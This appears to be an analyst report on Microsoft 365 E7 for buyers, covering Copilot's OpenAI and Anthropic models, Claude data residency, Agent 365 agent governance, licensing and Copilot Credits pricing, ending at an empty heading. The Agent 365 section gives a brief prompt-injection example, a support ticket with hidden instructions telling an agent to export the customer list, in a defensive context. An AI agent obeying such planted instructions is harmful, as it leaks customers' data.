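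Microsoft will show Cowork, Code and Autopilot to all users with a Copilot licence from the end of January 2027, whether or not they can use them, according to *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* by ChangePilot, a company that helps customers track changes to Microsoft 365. Organisations on Deferred release have until the end of February. Requests for access are likely to follow, so administrators should decide beforehand how to handle them.

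### Which models Copilot uses

Copilot ran on OpenAI's GPT models for most of its history. In September 2025, Microsoft began offering Anthropic's Claude in Researcher, an agent that writes long reports, and in Copilot Studio (Microsoft, 2025). Claude later became an option for editing spreadsheets in Excel.

Claude became available in the main Copilot chat on 9 March 2026. The model was Claude Sonnet, according to a copy of Microsoft's notice to administrators on PUPUWEB. Microsoft offered it alongside what it called the latest generation of OpenAI models, but did not give version numbers in its main announcements.

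The range grew quickly after that. *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (Berry, 2026) lists where Claude was available in June. Users could choose the larger Opus models in chat and when editing in Excel and PowerPoint, and support in Word was due next. Some features, including Cowork and the AI tools in SharePoint, used Claude by default. Office Watch's *Which Copilot Model Should You Use in Word?* covers later changes, as does a series of tests by an Australian IT consultant that includes CIAOPS's *Comparing LLMs in Copilot services* (2026).

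| When | Where | OpenAI models | Anthropic models |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Chat | Latest generation, versions not given | Claude Sonnet (Frontier program) |
| June 2026 | Cowork | GPT-5.5 (Frontier program) | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 |
| Summer 2026 | Word | GPT-5.6 | Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 |
| August 2026 | Cowork | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Fable 5 (preview) |

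In September, CIAOPS's *We have a new LLM in Copilot winner* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Cowork. The most recent test in the series, CIAOPS's *GPT 6.2 Astra beats Sol and Opus 5.5*, compares newer models in Cowork, although its author had not checked whether Microsoft offers them to every customer. The available versions change within weeks, so it matters more to a buyer that Copilot now offers recent models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the Copilot licence covers both in chat and in the Office applications.

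Researcher can use both companies' models on the same question. Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent* describes two ways to do this. In Critique, GPT writes a report and Claude then reviews it to improve its structure and completeness. In Model Council, GPT and Claude each write a separate report, and Researcher adds a summary of where they agree and disagree. Model Council is useful when a mistake would have serious consequences, because the reader can start by checking the claims on which the reports disagree.

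### Automatic routing

Copilot's Auto setting selects a model and an effort level for each task to balance quality, speed and cost, so users don't have to choose between models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. A short question can go to a fast, cheap model and a difficult analysis to a slower one. Employees can also pick an OpenAI or Anthropic model themselves, within limits their administrator sets.

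Whether users can choose the model depends on the application. In PowerPoint, they can pick Auto, ChatGPT or Claude from a menu, according to Microsoft's *Choose your model when editing with Copilot in PowerPoint*. A guide by the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB) lists Outlook and Teams as having only automatic model selection.

In one small test in July, futurework.blog's *Same prompt, different models* (2026) had Cowork build the same presentation with several settings. Auto cost about 30 per cent less than Opus alone, and the result was nearly as good. The post suggests that Auto may have used Opus for the slides and a lighter model for some of the research.

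The consultant's August test also suggests that automatic selection could be worthwhile. GPT-5.6 Sol used more than ten times as many credits as GPT-5.6 Terra on the same prompt, but Terra got the higher rating. This shows that the most expensive model isn't always the best choice. The test is too limited to rank the models, however, because it used only one prompt and another AI model, Grok, judged the results.

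The main complaint about Auto is that users can't tell which model they are getting. In July, Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed* reported that the names of GPT versions had disappeared from the menu, leaving Auto, Quick Response, Think Deeper and, for eligible users, Claude Opus. Microsoft's documentation describes on-screen indicators for Claude, but these would not show which GPT model had answered. A company that needs to reproduce work or explain how it was done should have staff select a model by hand where they can.

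This lack of visibility also makes it hard to know how much Copilot uses Microsoft's own models, known as MAI. Office Watch relayed reports that Microsoft was using them without telling customers, and called the models "largely untested". This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show which features might use the models.

Microsoft has been more open about Cowork 1, a model it announced in June for everyday tasks at a substantially lower cost. The company described it as "fine-tuned" and "post-trained", meaning it trained an existing model further. Microsoft did not name the underlying model in the announcement, so it is unclear whether Cowork 1 belongs to the MAI family.

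### Microsoft's position between OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft says it offers several models because no single laboratory is best at everything. Berry, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, thinks the company also wants to depend less on OpenAI. He argues that customers are still tied to a supplier, because they depend less on one model company but more on Microsoft, which decides which models to offer and on what terms.

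Berry also expected the cost of a second supplier to push Microsoft towards charging for usage as well as for seats. He last updated his report on 12 June, and four days later Microsoft released Cowork with a usage charge. The high cost of running long tasks would probably have led to usage charges even with a single supplier, so the timing doesn't prove that Anthropic was the cause.

Anthropic also competes with Microsoft in office software. In November it launched Claude Sheets and other office tools (Constantin, 2026, *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December*). The same week, news came out that Microsoft would switch Claude on for British customers. A week later, at Ignite, Microsoft described AI companies' new document and spreadsheet tools as proof that office work depends on Word, Excel and PowerPoint.

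For now, Microsoft gets strong models for Cowork, and Anthropic gets access to Microsoft's business customers. But any particular Claude model may not stay in Copilot for the length of a three-year E7 contract. Auto makes such changes less disruptive for most users, though they would be more disruptive for a company that has built agents around one model in Copilot Studio.

### What administrators must decide about Claude

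Using Claude in Copilot means sending company data to Anthropic. Under the original arrangement, in September 2025, that data left Microsoft's control and was subject to Anthropic's terms. Directions on Microsoft (2025) warned customers that they would lose many of the protections they had with OpenAI's models. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* (2025) criticised the lack of detail in audit records when Researcher used Claude.

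On 7 January 2026, Anthropic became a Microsoft subprocessor, a company that handles customer data on Microsoft's behalf, under Microsoft's contracts and supervision. Microsoft says its Product Terms and Data Protection Addendum now apply to Claude in Copilot, as does its promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims. Anthropic may use the data only to provide the service, and neither company uses it to train foundation models.

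The contract change did not affect where the data was processed. OpenAI's models in Copilot run in Microsoft's Azure cloud, but Berry reported in June that data for Claude still went from Azure to Anthropic's servers at Amazon or Google, mainly in the United States. For that reason Microsoft kept Claude off by default in the EU, the UK and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), whose members include Norway and Switzerland. It switched Claude on for most other commercial customers in January.

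The European defaults change on 9 December 2026. This is the position for an organisation that has never touched the setting:

| Region | Default before 9 December | Default from 9 December | Where Claude processes the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most commercial customers outside Europe | On | On | Mainly the United States |
| EU and EFTA | Off | On | Moving into the EU Data Boundary during December |
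| UK | Off | On | United States |
| Government and sovereign clouds | Not available | Not available | Does not apply |

The EU Data Boundary is Microsoft's contractual commitment to store and process customers' data within the EU and EFTA. Lamanna (2026), who runs Microsoft's Copilot business, announced on 5 November in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that the boundary would cover Claude in Copilot, including Cowork, by the end of the year. Lamanna added that Claude was off by default in the region. That plan had changed by 14 November, when Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that Microsoft would switch the models on unless an administrator disabled them first.

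Microsoft has promised to move the processing by the end of 2026, starting in December, but the new default takes effect on 9 December. Claude could therefore be on for European organisations for a short time before the move is complete. Those only allowed to use Claude inside the boundary can avoid this by turning it off now and turning it on again once Microsoft confirms that the move is finished.

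British organisations have a harder decision, because the EU Data Boundary doesn't include the UK. Constantin, citing The Register, says Anthropic processes British customers' data in the United States, and ChangePilot notes that Microsoft has not announced a UK alternative. Claude is on by default for British companies, with the same contractual protections that European companies get but no promise that the data will stay in the region.

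Some European organisations are already using Claude without having chosen to. Microsoft gave them a separate setting that allowed Claude only in Office applications, starting with Excel and PowerPoint. It was on by default for organisations that joined after 25 March 2026, and the processing took place outside the EU Data Boundary. Microsoft will retire this setting on 9 December and, according to ChangePilot, give everyone in those organisations access to Claude across Copilot. Administrators who chose the Office-only setting as a compromise will therefore get the broadest access unless they change the setting first.

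The control is in the Microsoft 365 admin center, on the Copilot settings page for AI providers operating as Microsoft subprocessors. An administrator can allow Claude for all users, no users, or specific users and groups. Microsoft will respect the choice after 9 December, and administrators can change it at any time.

Berry found in June that Cowork and the AI features in SharePoint did not work with Claude turned off. Microsoft has since added OpenAI models to Cowork, so Cowork may now work without Claude. A company that plans to keep Claude off should test the features it needs before it pays for E7. Berry advised disabling Claude until any questions about data were answered, which is sensible for a company with strict rules on where its data goes, but there is less reason to do so if the company already accepts American processing under Microsoft's contract.

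Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, are off by default in every region because Anthropic requires the right to keep data from them, in most cases for up to 30 days. Microsoft warns that Anthropic's terms, not Microsoft's, govern this data, and that processing may take place outside the customer's region. It also lists Fable 5 as a preview model, which it doesn't recommend for production work. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Microsoft objected to the retention policy.

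An organisation can still test these models safely by limiting them to a small group that works with public or low-risk information. The European commitment that Lamanna announced does not change Anthropic's right to keep the data.

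## Agent 365 and the Entra Suite: managing AI agents

Employees build simple agents in Copilot, developers build larger ones in Copilot Studio or on other companies' platforms, and some employees install agents such as OpenClaw or Claude Code on their computers. Microsoft sells Agent 365 as a way to find and control all these agents. It sells the Entra Suite partly as extra protection.

### Why companies lose track of agents

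An agent needs access to company data and tools to be useful. When Microsoft (2026) launched Agent 365 on 1 May, it warned that an agent with more access than it needs can expose confidential files within seconds while doing a task that looks helpful. If the employee who built an agent leaves, the agent may keep running with the same access and with nobody responsible for it.

When it announced Agent 365 in November 2025, Microsoft (2025) proposed that companies manage agents the way they manage people. An employee has an account, a manager, limited access and a last day at work, and Agent 365 gives agents a rough equivalent of each.

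In March 2026, Microsoft could see more than 500,000 agents inside its own company. Tens of millions had appeared in the registry during the preview. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) put the total at nearly 40 million across tens of thousands of companies. At Ignite in November, Microsoft (2026) raised it to more than 50 million.

These totals give little indication of how much work the agents do. In March, Microsoft also reported that its internal agents produced more than 65,000 responses a day for employees. That averages about one response per agent every eight days, so many of the 500,000 were probably idle, although some may do background work that produces no response.

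The totals are also a poor measure of sales, because every Microsoft cloud subscriber gets the registry at no extra cost, and it includes Microsoft's own ready-made agents as well as those customers build. Growth since the launch is unclear too, because the registry already held tens of millions of agents before Agent 365 went on sale.

### One agent from registration to removal

One of Microsoft's examples is an agent that sorts support tickets. A company's support team might build it in Copilot Studio and run it in the background, with its own permissions instead of an employee's.

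The registry in the Microsoft 365 admin center lists the organisation's agents and shows who owns each one. An administrator can approve, block, delete or reassign an agent. A separate map shows how the agents connect to each other.

The agent also gets an account in Entra, the directory that also holds employees' accounts. Microsoft calls this Entra Agent ID. The account has a unique identifier and a display name but, according to Microsoft, no credentials of its own. The agent signs in through a blueprint, a template that can serve many similar agents. Each agent inherits the blueprint's permissions, according to the technical blog RebelAdmin, but keeps its own sign-in log, and an administrator can suspend it individually. An agent that has to send email or join meetings can also have a user account with a mailbox.

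The company then puts people in charge of the agent. An owner looks after the technical setup, a sponsor answers for the agent's purpose and decides whether to keep it, and a manager can request access for it. Microsoft says in one part of its documentation that every agent must have at least one sponsor, but in another that a company can assign sponsors after creating the agent. Administrators should check for agents without a sponsor, since the product is supposed to prevent that.

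Next, the company decides what the agent can reach, which might include the ticket system and customer records but not payroll. Conditional Access, the Entra feature that checks sign-ins against a company's rules, can refuse access if the agent shows signs of compromise. Administrators can also limit which tools the agent uses. In November, Microsoft began previewing temporary privileges for agents, which let an agent hold a powerful permission only while it is needed (Microsoft, 2026).

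If a customer includes a card number in a ticket, a data loss prevention rule in Purview can stop the agent from passing it on. The sensitivity labels on the files the agent reads also apply to it, and the audit log records its activity, which lawyers and investigators can search.

Someone could also send a support ticket with hidden instructions telling the agent to export the customer list. Defender is supposed to detect and block attacks on agents and give security staff the details they need to investigate. It also looks for weaknesses in an agent's setup. Microsoft's launch post gives no detection rates, so a company should run its own attacks on a test agent.

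When the support team stops using the agent, an administrator can delete it by hand, or the company can set rules in advance that expire inactive agents, flag those without owners and block risky ones. When someone deletes an agent's identity, Entra automatically cleans up related records. Microsoft uses soft deletion, which normally leaves time to reverse a mistake. Entra's lifecycle policies for agents, which are part of this automation, are in preview, according to Entra Diff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, a page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation.

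A company can do part of this without buying Agent 365. The division below comes from Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 13 August 2026* (2026).

| | With a Microsoft cloud subscription | With an Agent 365 licence |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | Registry, basic usage figures, discovery of AI on devices | Agents from other platforms, agent map, advanced usage figures |
| Identity and access | Agent identity | Conditional Access, identity protection, identity governance, limits on tools |
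| Data | Audit logs and legal search | Data loss prevention, sensitivity labels, insider risk, retention |
| Threats | Blocking unapproved agents on devices | Checks for weaknesses, threat detection and blocking, investigation |
| Removal | Blocking and deleting by hand | Automatic rules |

The free column slightly overstates what is free. Microsoft includes audit logs and legal search in both of its lists without explaining the difference. Finding agents on employees' devices also requires Defender for Endpoint Plan 2, according to Digital Matters' *Microsoft Ignite 2026 for Small Organizations* (2026), and that plan comes with E5 but not E3. Still, a company doesn't need E7 just to get an inventory of the agents built on Microsoft's platforms.

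### Why Directions on Microsoft calls it a set of features

The ticket agent passes through the admin center, Entra, Purview and Defender, and the last three existed long before Agent 365. This is why *Agent 365* (Miller, 2025) calls the product "more a collection of loosely coupled features than a single service".

The contract terms in Microsoft's *Agent 365* allow Defender, Entra and Purview each to copy, process and store the data involved. The data is subject to the terms of whichever product holds it. The customer is responsible for checking that these transfers meet its own compliance rules.

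Until August 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed the Entra product that provided each control. Conditional Access for agents came from Entra ID Plan 1, identity protection from Plan 2, and network controls from Entra Internet Access. According to Entra Diff's *Licensing Agent Id* (2026), Microsoft then replaced this list with a general statement that customers need Agent 365, either included in E7 or added to E5 or another qualifying plan.

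Microsoft presents the same design as an advantage, because IT and security staff can keep using tools they already know. That is true for a company that has set those tools up well. A company that has never labelled its sensitive files will gain little from an agent that respects labels. If its security team uses another supplier's products, the team will have to learn Microsoft's. The bundle does add the registry and the agent map, which are new.

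Separate tools can also leave each team with only part of the information about a risky agent. In November, Microsoft began previewing a shared risk rating that appears in the admin center, Defender, Entra and Purview.

### Which agents it covers

Agent 365 is not limited to Microsoft's own agents, but what a company has to do first depends on where an agent comes from.

| Kind of agent | Examples | What has to happen first |
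|---|---|---|
| Made by Microsoft or on its platforms | Copilot's ready-made agents, Copilot Studio, Microsoft Foundry | Little or nothing |
| Sold by partner companies | Genspark, Zendesk, Egnyte, n8n | The supplier builds in support |
| Built on other companies' platforms | Amazon, Google, Salesforce, Databricks | An administrator connects the platform |
| Running on an employee's computer | OpenClaw, Claude Code | Defender and Intune manage the computer |
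| Built in-house with other tools | Agents made with an open-source framework | A developer adds Microsoft's software kit |

When Microsoft announced Agent 365, Nirav Shah, the vice president in charge of the product, set out what an agent must do for a company to manage it fully. According to *From Innovation to Enterprise Trust with Microsoft Agent 365* (Shah, 2025), the agent must sign in within the company's own environment, accept limits on its access, follow company policy when it uses tools, and report its activity in enough detail for an audit.

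Agents built elsewhere often don't do all this. At the time of the announcement, Directions on Microsoft (2025) reported that developers needed Microsoft's software kit to build agents that work with Agent 365. In September 2026, Miller still warned that many agents would not work with it unless they were modified.

An administrator can now connect another company's platform to Agent 365 once, and its agents appear in the registry without any change to their code. The registry shows where each agent came from, who owns it and which tools it uses. For some platforms, it also shows what people asked the agent to do and whether it succeeded. The functions vary by platform, so a company with many agents on Databricks, for example, should ask whether Agent 365 can stop them or only list them.

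Nobody has to register agents that run on employees' computers. OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant, can run on a laptop without the IT department's knowledge. Defender and Intune can find such agents without their developers' help. At launch, they could do this only for OpenClaw on Windows. Intune blocked "common ways" of running it, which suggests that a determined employee could find another way. At Ignite, Microsoft also announced controls that restrict a risky agent without restricting the employee's own access.

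Microsoft has a commercial reason to cover its competitors' agents. In *Microsoft Agent 365 Turns Shadow AI Into a Governed Asset Class*, Kirkpatrick and Shimmin (2026) read the launch as a sign that Microsoft wants to own this layer of control wherever agents run. Miller compares Entra's role to that of Active Directory, the older Microsoft directory that made Windows hard for companies to leave. A company that gives all its agents Entra identities would have similar trouble switching. Other suppliers keep their own records of agents, though. Workday, for example, has its own registry and, according to Microsoft, is also building products that work with Agent 365.

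### What was missing at launch

Agents that act for a particular user were fully supported from 1 May. According to Microsoft's launch post, agents with their own permissions were generally available if they worked behind the scenes, like the ticket agent, and in preview only if they took part in a team's work. Microsoft's message to resellers the same day was less precise about this.

Several other functions were missing or unfinished, and most of the additions since then are previews.

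| Function | On 1 May 2026 | In late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents on employees' computers | Frontier program, OpenClaw only | Generally available |
| Agents from other platforms | Preview, for Amazon and Google | Preview, with more platforms |
| Entra identities for those agents | Not among the launch features | Rolling out for 11 platforms, due to finish in December |
| Shared risk rating | Not yet in preview | Preview |
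| Managing agents across several Microsoft 365 environments | Not among the launch features | Public preview |
| Analysis of what agents cost and achieve | Not among the launch features | Frontier program |

Microsoft had also promised a June preview of tools that show what a local agent can reach and stop it if it behaves maliciously. By late July, Microsoft listed protecting local agents while they run among the functions that depend on E5.

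American government customers are further behind. Miller reports that their version, G7, was due on 1 October in the most widely used government environment, and that many E7 features would be added later.

### Who needs a licence

Each Agent 365 licence covers one person and every agent connected with that person, at no extra charge per agent so far. Microsoft sets no fixed limit on how many agents a licensed person can oversee.

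Who needs a licence depends on whose permissions the agent uses. Microsoft distinguishes between delegated access, where an agent works on behalf of a person, and own access, where its permissions aren't tied to any user. An assistant that organises an employee's inbox uses delegated access, so that employee needs a licence. The ticket agent has its own access, so the people responsible for it need one.

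The rule has changed several times:

- During the preview, companies assigned licences to the agents themselves, as Licensing School's *Agent 365 GA announcement* explains.
- In March, Microsoft (2026) told customers that only users of agents with premium functions would need a licence. Administrators and people who created agents would not, unless they also used them.
- In April, the licence in Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 2 April 2026* (2026) applied to agents acting on behalf of a user.
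- On launch day, the requirement in Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 1 May 2026* (2026) extended to anyone who interacts with, manages or sponsors an agent that uses premium functions.
- By late July, the list in Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 27 July 2026* (2026) was narrower. It required licences for people who delegate their access to agents, and for the owner, sponsor or manager of an agent with its own access.

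The August version keeps the narrower list. Microsoft still recommends, but does not require, licences for everyone who uses agents and for all Copilot users.

Each Agent 365 user also needs a qualifying base plan. E7 includes one, so this requirement affects only companies that buy Agent 365 separately. Under Microsoft's August rules, E3 with both the Defender and Purview suites added qualifies, as do the plans that qualified in June. Microsoft's published contract terms have not listed that E3 combination, so an E3 customer should get written confirmation before relying on it. Companies with signed contracts don't have to meet the base plan requirement until they renew.

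### Where the rule is unclear

The July list only partly replaced the launch-day rule. Later in the same document, and again in August, Microsoft stated that anyone who interacts with an agent that uses premium functions still needs a licence.

The two wordings can require very different numbers of licences. Microsoft's example of an agent with its own access is AskHR, which answers employees' questions about personnel matters. If 5,000 employees use it, only the people responsible for it, perhaps one to three, need licences under the narrower list. Under the broader sentence, all 5,000 users need them, which would cost $75,000 a month at the $15 list price.

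Microsoft probably means the narrower list, since it is newer and directly answers the question of who needs a licence. But Microsoft warns that these answers are for information only and that the customer's contract takes priority. A company with a widely used agent would be safer getting Microsoft's interpretation in writing.

Agents that run under their author's identity are another difficult case. A customer told Microsoft in March that most agents would connect this way (Microsoft, 2026). If a finance analyst builds an agent that uses the analyst's own access, and 50 colleagues then ask it questions, only the analyst has delegated any access. Under the July wording, the analyst would need a licence and the colleagues might not. But Microsoft prohibits pooling arrangements that reduce the number of licences, and could object to this one.

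Staff can also benefit from Agent 365 without using an agent. If Defender stops an agent from leaking the customer list, the whole company benefits. Miller points out that many of the functions help the organisation more than the individual licence holder, and expects Microsoft to eventually push companies to license all their staff, as it did with E5's security features. The narrower list in July moved away from that, but Microsoft still advises customers to license widely and could change its position again.

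Microsoft enforces the rule through the contract rather than a technical block. Some monitoring functions turn on as soon as a company assigns its first licence, so a company could break the rule without noticing. Microsoft admits that its guidance is hard to apply because customers have limited information about who uses which agents.

Until that improves, Microsoft suggests combining two reports from the admin center, neither of which requires an Agent 365 licence. One shows how many people used agents in Copilot during the past 30 days, and the other lists the owners of registered agents. Together they give a reasonable estimate, but it leaves out people who use agents only outside Copilot.

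### What the Entra Suite adds

Microsoft designed the three main parts of the $12 Entra Suite for people and has since extended some of their functions to agents.

ID Governance manages who has access to what, and for how long. A new accountant might get access to the finance system automatically, need a manager's approval for the payroll files, and lose access to both when they leave the company. For agents, it adds sponsors, access requests and expiry dates.

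Private Access connects employees to a company's internal applications. It replaces the traditional VPN, which often gives people access to more of the network than they need. Miller thinks it might also let agents from outside the organisation reach internal systems.

Internet Access filters traffic to websites and online services. Agents need similar limits because they work faster than people and can send data to a dangerous site before anyone notices. Network controls let a company restrict an agent to approved destinations, filter the files it transfers and block some attacks hidden in prompts.

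Much of this no longer depends on the Entra Suite. In August, Microsoft listed identity governance and network security for agents as functions of Agent 365.

| Function for agents | Does a company with E5 and Agent 365 also need the Entra Suite? |
|---|---|
| Identity governance | No, according to Microsoft's August list |
| Network controls for agents in the cloud | No |
| Network controls for agents on employees' computers | Yes, or a separate Entra product |
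| Private Access for agents | Unclear |

On these terms, the suite's clearest benefit for managing agents is control over the network traffic of local agents such as OpenClaw. A company that bans local agents, or has few of them, would be paying mainly for features for human users.

Miller calls the Entra Suite's exact value in E7 unclear. Directions on Microsoft has seen weak demand for it as a separate product since July 2024, which suggests that many customers also found its value unclear. Some may already have had a VPN or web filter from another supplier. Their reasons for not buying the Entra Suite still apply when it is part of E7.

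Microsoft says companies have to manage people's access properly before they can do the same for agents. In its November Entra announcement, it quoted a practitioner who warned, "If you're not doing it for humans today, you're going to struggle with agents." It also argued that agents inherit the unnecessary privileges and weak controls a company already has.

This is a good argument for tidying up employees' access before introducing many agents, since an agent with delegated access can use whatever its user can reach. It is a weaker argument for buying the Entra Suite, because a company can do some of the tidying with the Entra ID Plan 2 included in E5 or with another supplier's product. The suite is worth most to a company that still relies on an old VPN and has no regular process for reviewing access.

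## Usage charges on top of the licence

Microsoft charges $99 for an E7 seat however many agents the user manages, but running those agents often costs extra. Each step an agent takes uses computing power, and Microsoft recovers part of the cost through a separate charge based on how much work the agents do.

Office software didn't need usage charges on top of the licence. Word and Excel were expensive to develop, but an extra user costs Microsoft very little, so it could charge the same for someone who opens Excel once a month as for someone who uses it all day. *Protect your wallet* (Niiranen, 2026) points out that a language model costs money every time it runs. An employee who only chats with Copilot costs fairly little, because one person can type only so many questions in a day. With Cowork, the same employee can start several long tasks and leave them running, and an Autopilot can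 start work without anyone asking.

Microsoft and other suppliers measure model use in tokens, small units of text. The price of a token keeps falling, but Gartner still expects the cost of running each agent workflow to rise more than fivefold through 2028, according to Shelton (2026) in *Meter Made*. Fortune (2026) reported that Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chipmaker Nvidia, said computing already costs his team far more than its employees do. An AI research team at Nvidia is an extreme case, but a flat price is hard to set for any company. A price high enough to cover the heaviest users would overcharge everyone else, while a price based on average use would lose Microsoft money on the heaviest users.

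### From Nadella's forecast to the first bills

On 4 March, Nadella forecast that subscriptions with usage limits plus metered charges would become the norm for software agents as well as employees. "It doesn't matter if it's a person or an agent", he said in remarks quoted by Foley. He also said the change had already begun in coding and would follow in office work.

In June, Microsoft switched GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers, to billing by tokens. Some users said their monthly bills rose from $39 to more than $3,000, according to the technology publication Every. Their complaints show how much usage a flat price can cover, though not what a typical programmer pays. Nadella said on an earnings call in 2026 that every per-user business at Microsoft would become "a per-user and usage business", according to the newsletter ARPU.

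Five days after the forecast, Microsoft announced E7 without any metering terms. It released the terms for Cowork on 16 June, when it made the feature generally available and began billing for it. Organisations that had used Cowork in the Frontier program paid no usage charges until 1 July. A company that bought E7 on 1 May waited more than six weeks to learn what Cowork, one of the suite's most heavily promoted features, would cost.

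*Updates to the Copilot Premium pricing model* (Asböck, 2026) describes the general division Microsoft set out in September: everyday use of Copilot stays in the licence, while Cowork, Code, Autopilot and parts of Copilot in SharePoint use Copilot Credits, Microsoft's unit for charging by usage.

### The small-business rules do not apply to E7

Microsoft also plans to turn on usage-based billing by default for Copilot Business, the version for small companies. It first set the date at 2 November, then moved it to 1 December. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* that on 4 November Microsoft postponed the change again, to between January and March 2027. The change will apply to new Copilot Business purchases through Microsoft's partners, with a default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month that partners can change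 or set to zero.

E7 includes the enterprise version of Copilot, so neither the billing nor the limit is automatic. An administrator has to set up both.

The 4,000 credits are a cap on spending, not a free allowance. A small company pays for every credit its employees use, up to about $40 per person.

### What E7 includes and what uses credits

These terms come from Microsoft's licensing documents for the Copilot licence, and they apply to E7 customers because E7 includes that licence. The August edition of Microsoft's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026) states that the licence includes no Cowork usage. Shelton, who advises companies on Microsoft contracts at Directions on Microsoft, confirms that E7 includes the Copilot seat but not the credits.

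The table draws mainly on an October version of Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance*. The rates for simple agents come from Collab365's *Microsoft starts metering Copilot agents and Cowork with pay-as-you-go credits*, and the Cowork estimates come from Licensing School's *Copilot Credits Guide* (2026).

| Work | Does E7 cover it? | Credits where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in chat and the Office applications | Yes, with limits on some models | Depends on the model |
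| Researcher, Analyst and Facilitator (an agent for meetings) | Yes | None |
| Cowork tasks | No | Light task from 100, heavy task over 700 |
| Simpler Copilot Studio agents | Yes, for licensed employees in Microsoft's own applications, within fair-use limits | 1 for a scripted answer, 2 for a generated one, 5 for an action |
| Copilot Studio agents for complex, multi-step work | No | Depends on the task; building them with AI also uses credits |
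| Building an app in Cowork (preview) | No | 250 to more than 1,350 per app |
| Hosting and running that app (preview) | No | 10 to 5,000 per app per month |
| Other software that calls Work IQ | No | Variable, plus 0.1 for each use of a tool |

The limits on chat and Office use are recent. Until November, employees who reached the limit for a model could no longer use it. Now they can either continue with Auto, which uses no credits, or keep the model they selected and have their employer pay for it, according to Topedia Blog's *Copilot Premium users can keep using AI models after reaching their limit* (2026). The paid option appears only if an administrator has set it up. Microsoft's licensing guidance gives no figure for the limits.

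The most advanced models may use credits from the first prompt. Topedia Blog describes a new icon in Copilot Chat that marks models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, and separately marks other models that use credits once the limit is reached. A filled icon means Copilot is using credits, and typing /cost shows the current session's details. A company should check this with a test account before telling staff that chat is free.

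The exemption for simpler Copilot Studio agents applies when an employee with a Copilot licence signs in and uses one. An agent that sorts support tickets in the background with its own permissions has no signed-in user, so it would probably use credits even if everyone in the support team has E7. Agent 365 lets the company manage that agent but doesn't cover its usage charges.

In October, Microsoft's guidance still listed Anthropic's models as a requirement for Cowork, so a company that keeps them switched off may have no Cowork bill.

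### The price of a credit

A credit costs one US cent. With pay-as-you-go, Microsoft bills each month's usage after the month ends, and the customer makes no commitment.

Companies can also buy a year's credits in advance. The discount starts at 5 per cent for 300,000 credits and rises to 20 per cent for 300 million. Unused credits expire at the end of the year, so the small discounts are risky. A company that prepays $2,850 for 300,000 credits would have spent less on pay-as-you-go if it ends up using fewer than 285,000. Prepaid and pay-as-you-go credits both count towards a company's Azure commitment, the amount it has promised to spend on Microsoft's cloud, so credits may effectively cost less for a customer that is behind on that commitment.

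The number of credits a task will use is much harder to predict than the price of a credit. Microsoft calculates it from the model, the company information Cowork has to retrieve, the tools it uses and how long it runs. For planning, Microsoft sorts tasks into three sizes. A light task uses a few sources and produces at most one output, a medium task draws on several sources and produces at least two, and a heavy task searches widely and produces many. Preparing a briefing, a presentation and an email for a customer meeting is therefore at least a medium task.

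Microsoft revised these estimates in July, a month after the first edition of its guide, raising the minimum for a light task from 70 credits to 100 and lowering the threshold for a heavy task from 1,500 to 700.

### Three users of Cowork

The example below uses 100 credits for a light task, 500 for a medium one and 1,200 for a heavy one. These figures come from Christopher S. Penn's *How Much Will Microsoft Copilot Cowork Actually Cost?* (2026), which builds on Microsoft's planning spreadsheet. Microsoft based that spreadsheet on the assumption that every task ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The numbers of tasks are assumed for this example.

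| User | Assumed Cowork tasks per month | Credits | Cost on top of E7 | Total with E7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 8 light, 1 medium | 1,300 | $13 | $112 |
| Regular | 20 light, 4 medium, 1 heavy | 5,200 | $52 | $151 |
| Heavy | 40 light, 20 medium, 8 heavy | 23,600 | $236 | $335 |

The heavy user costs 18 times as much in credits as the light user, though both have the same licence. If a company had 600 light users, 300 regular users and 100 heavy users on E7, Cowork would cost $47,000 a month on top of $99,000 for the seats. The heavy users would account for half of the Cowork charge. Prepaying for 30 million credits at a 10 per cent discount would save the company $30,000 on an annual credit bill of $564,000.

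The heavy user's figure is also the least certain, because the number of credits a heavy task can use has no upper limit. If each heavy task took 3,000 credits instead of 1,200, that user would cost $380 a month on top of the licence.

Other published estimates assume more use. A calculator from the Australian firm CCP allows 8,225 credits a month for a manager, 14,250 for an office worker, 14,625 for someone who deals with customers and 22,800 for a technical worker. That is between $82 and $228 per person, so even the manager costs more than the regular user in the table. Witivio's *FinOps guide · Microsoft Copilot* includes a similar calculator, with starting values taken from use of Cowork in the Frontier program. People in that program had chosen early access and were not yet paying for each task, so they probably used Cowork more than most employees would.

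Microsoft has also published a much lower estimate. It gave small companies an example of what 4,000 credits can do in a month: weekly preparation for a customer meeting, a weekly inbox review, a weekly sales review, two responses to requests for proposals and a pitch deck (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*). That is about 15 tasks averaging 270 credits each, although several sound like medium or heavy work. Cheaper models may explain part of the difference. Because the estimates differ so much, a company would get a better figure from a month's trial with a few employees in each department than from any calculator.

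### A $100 session

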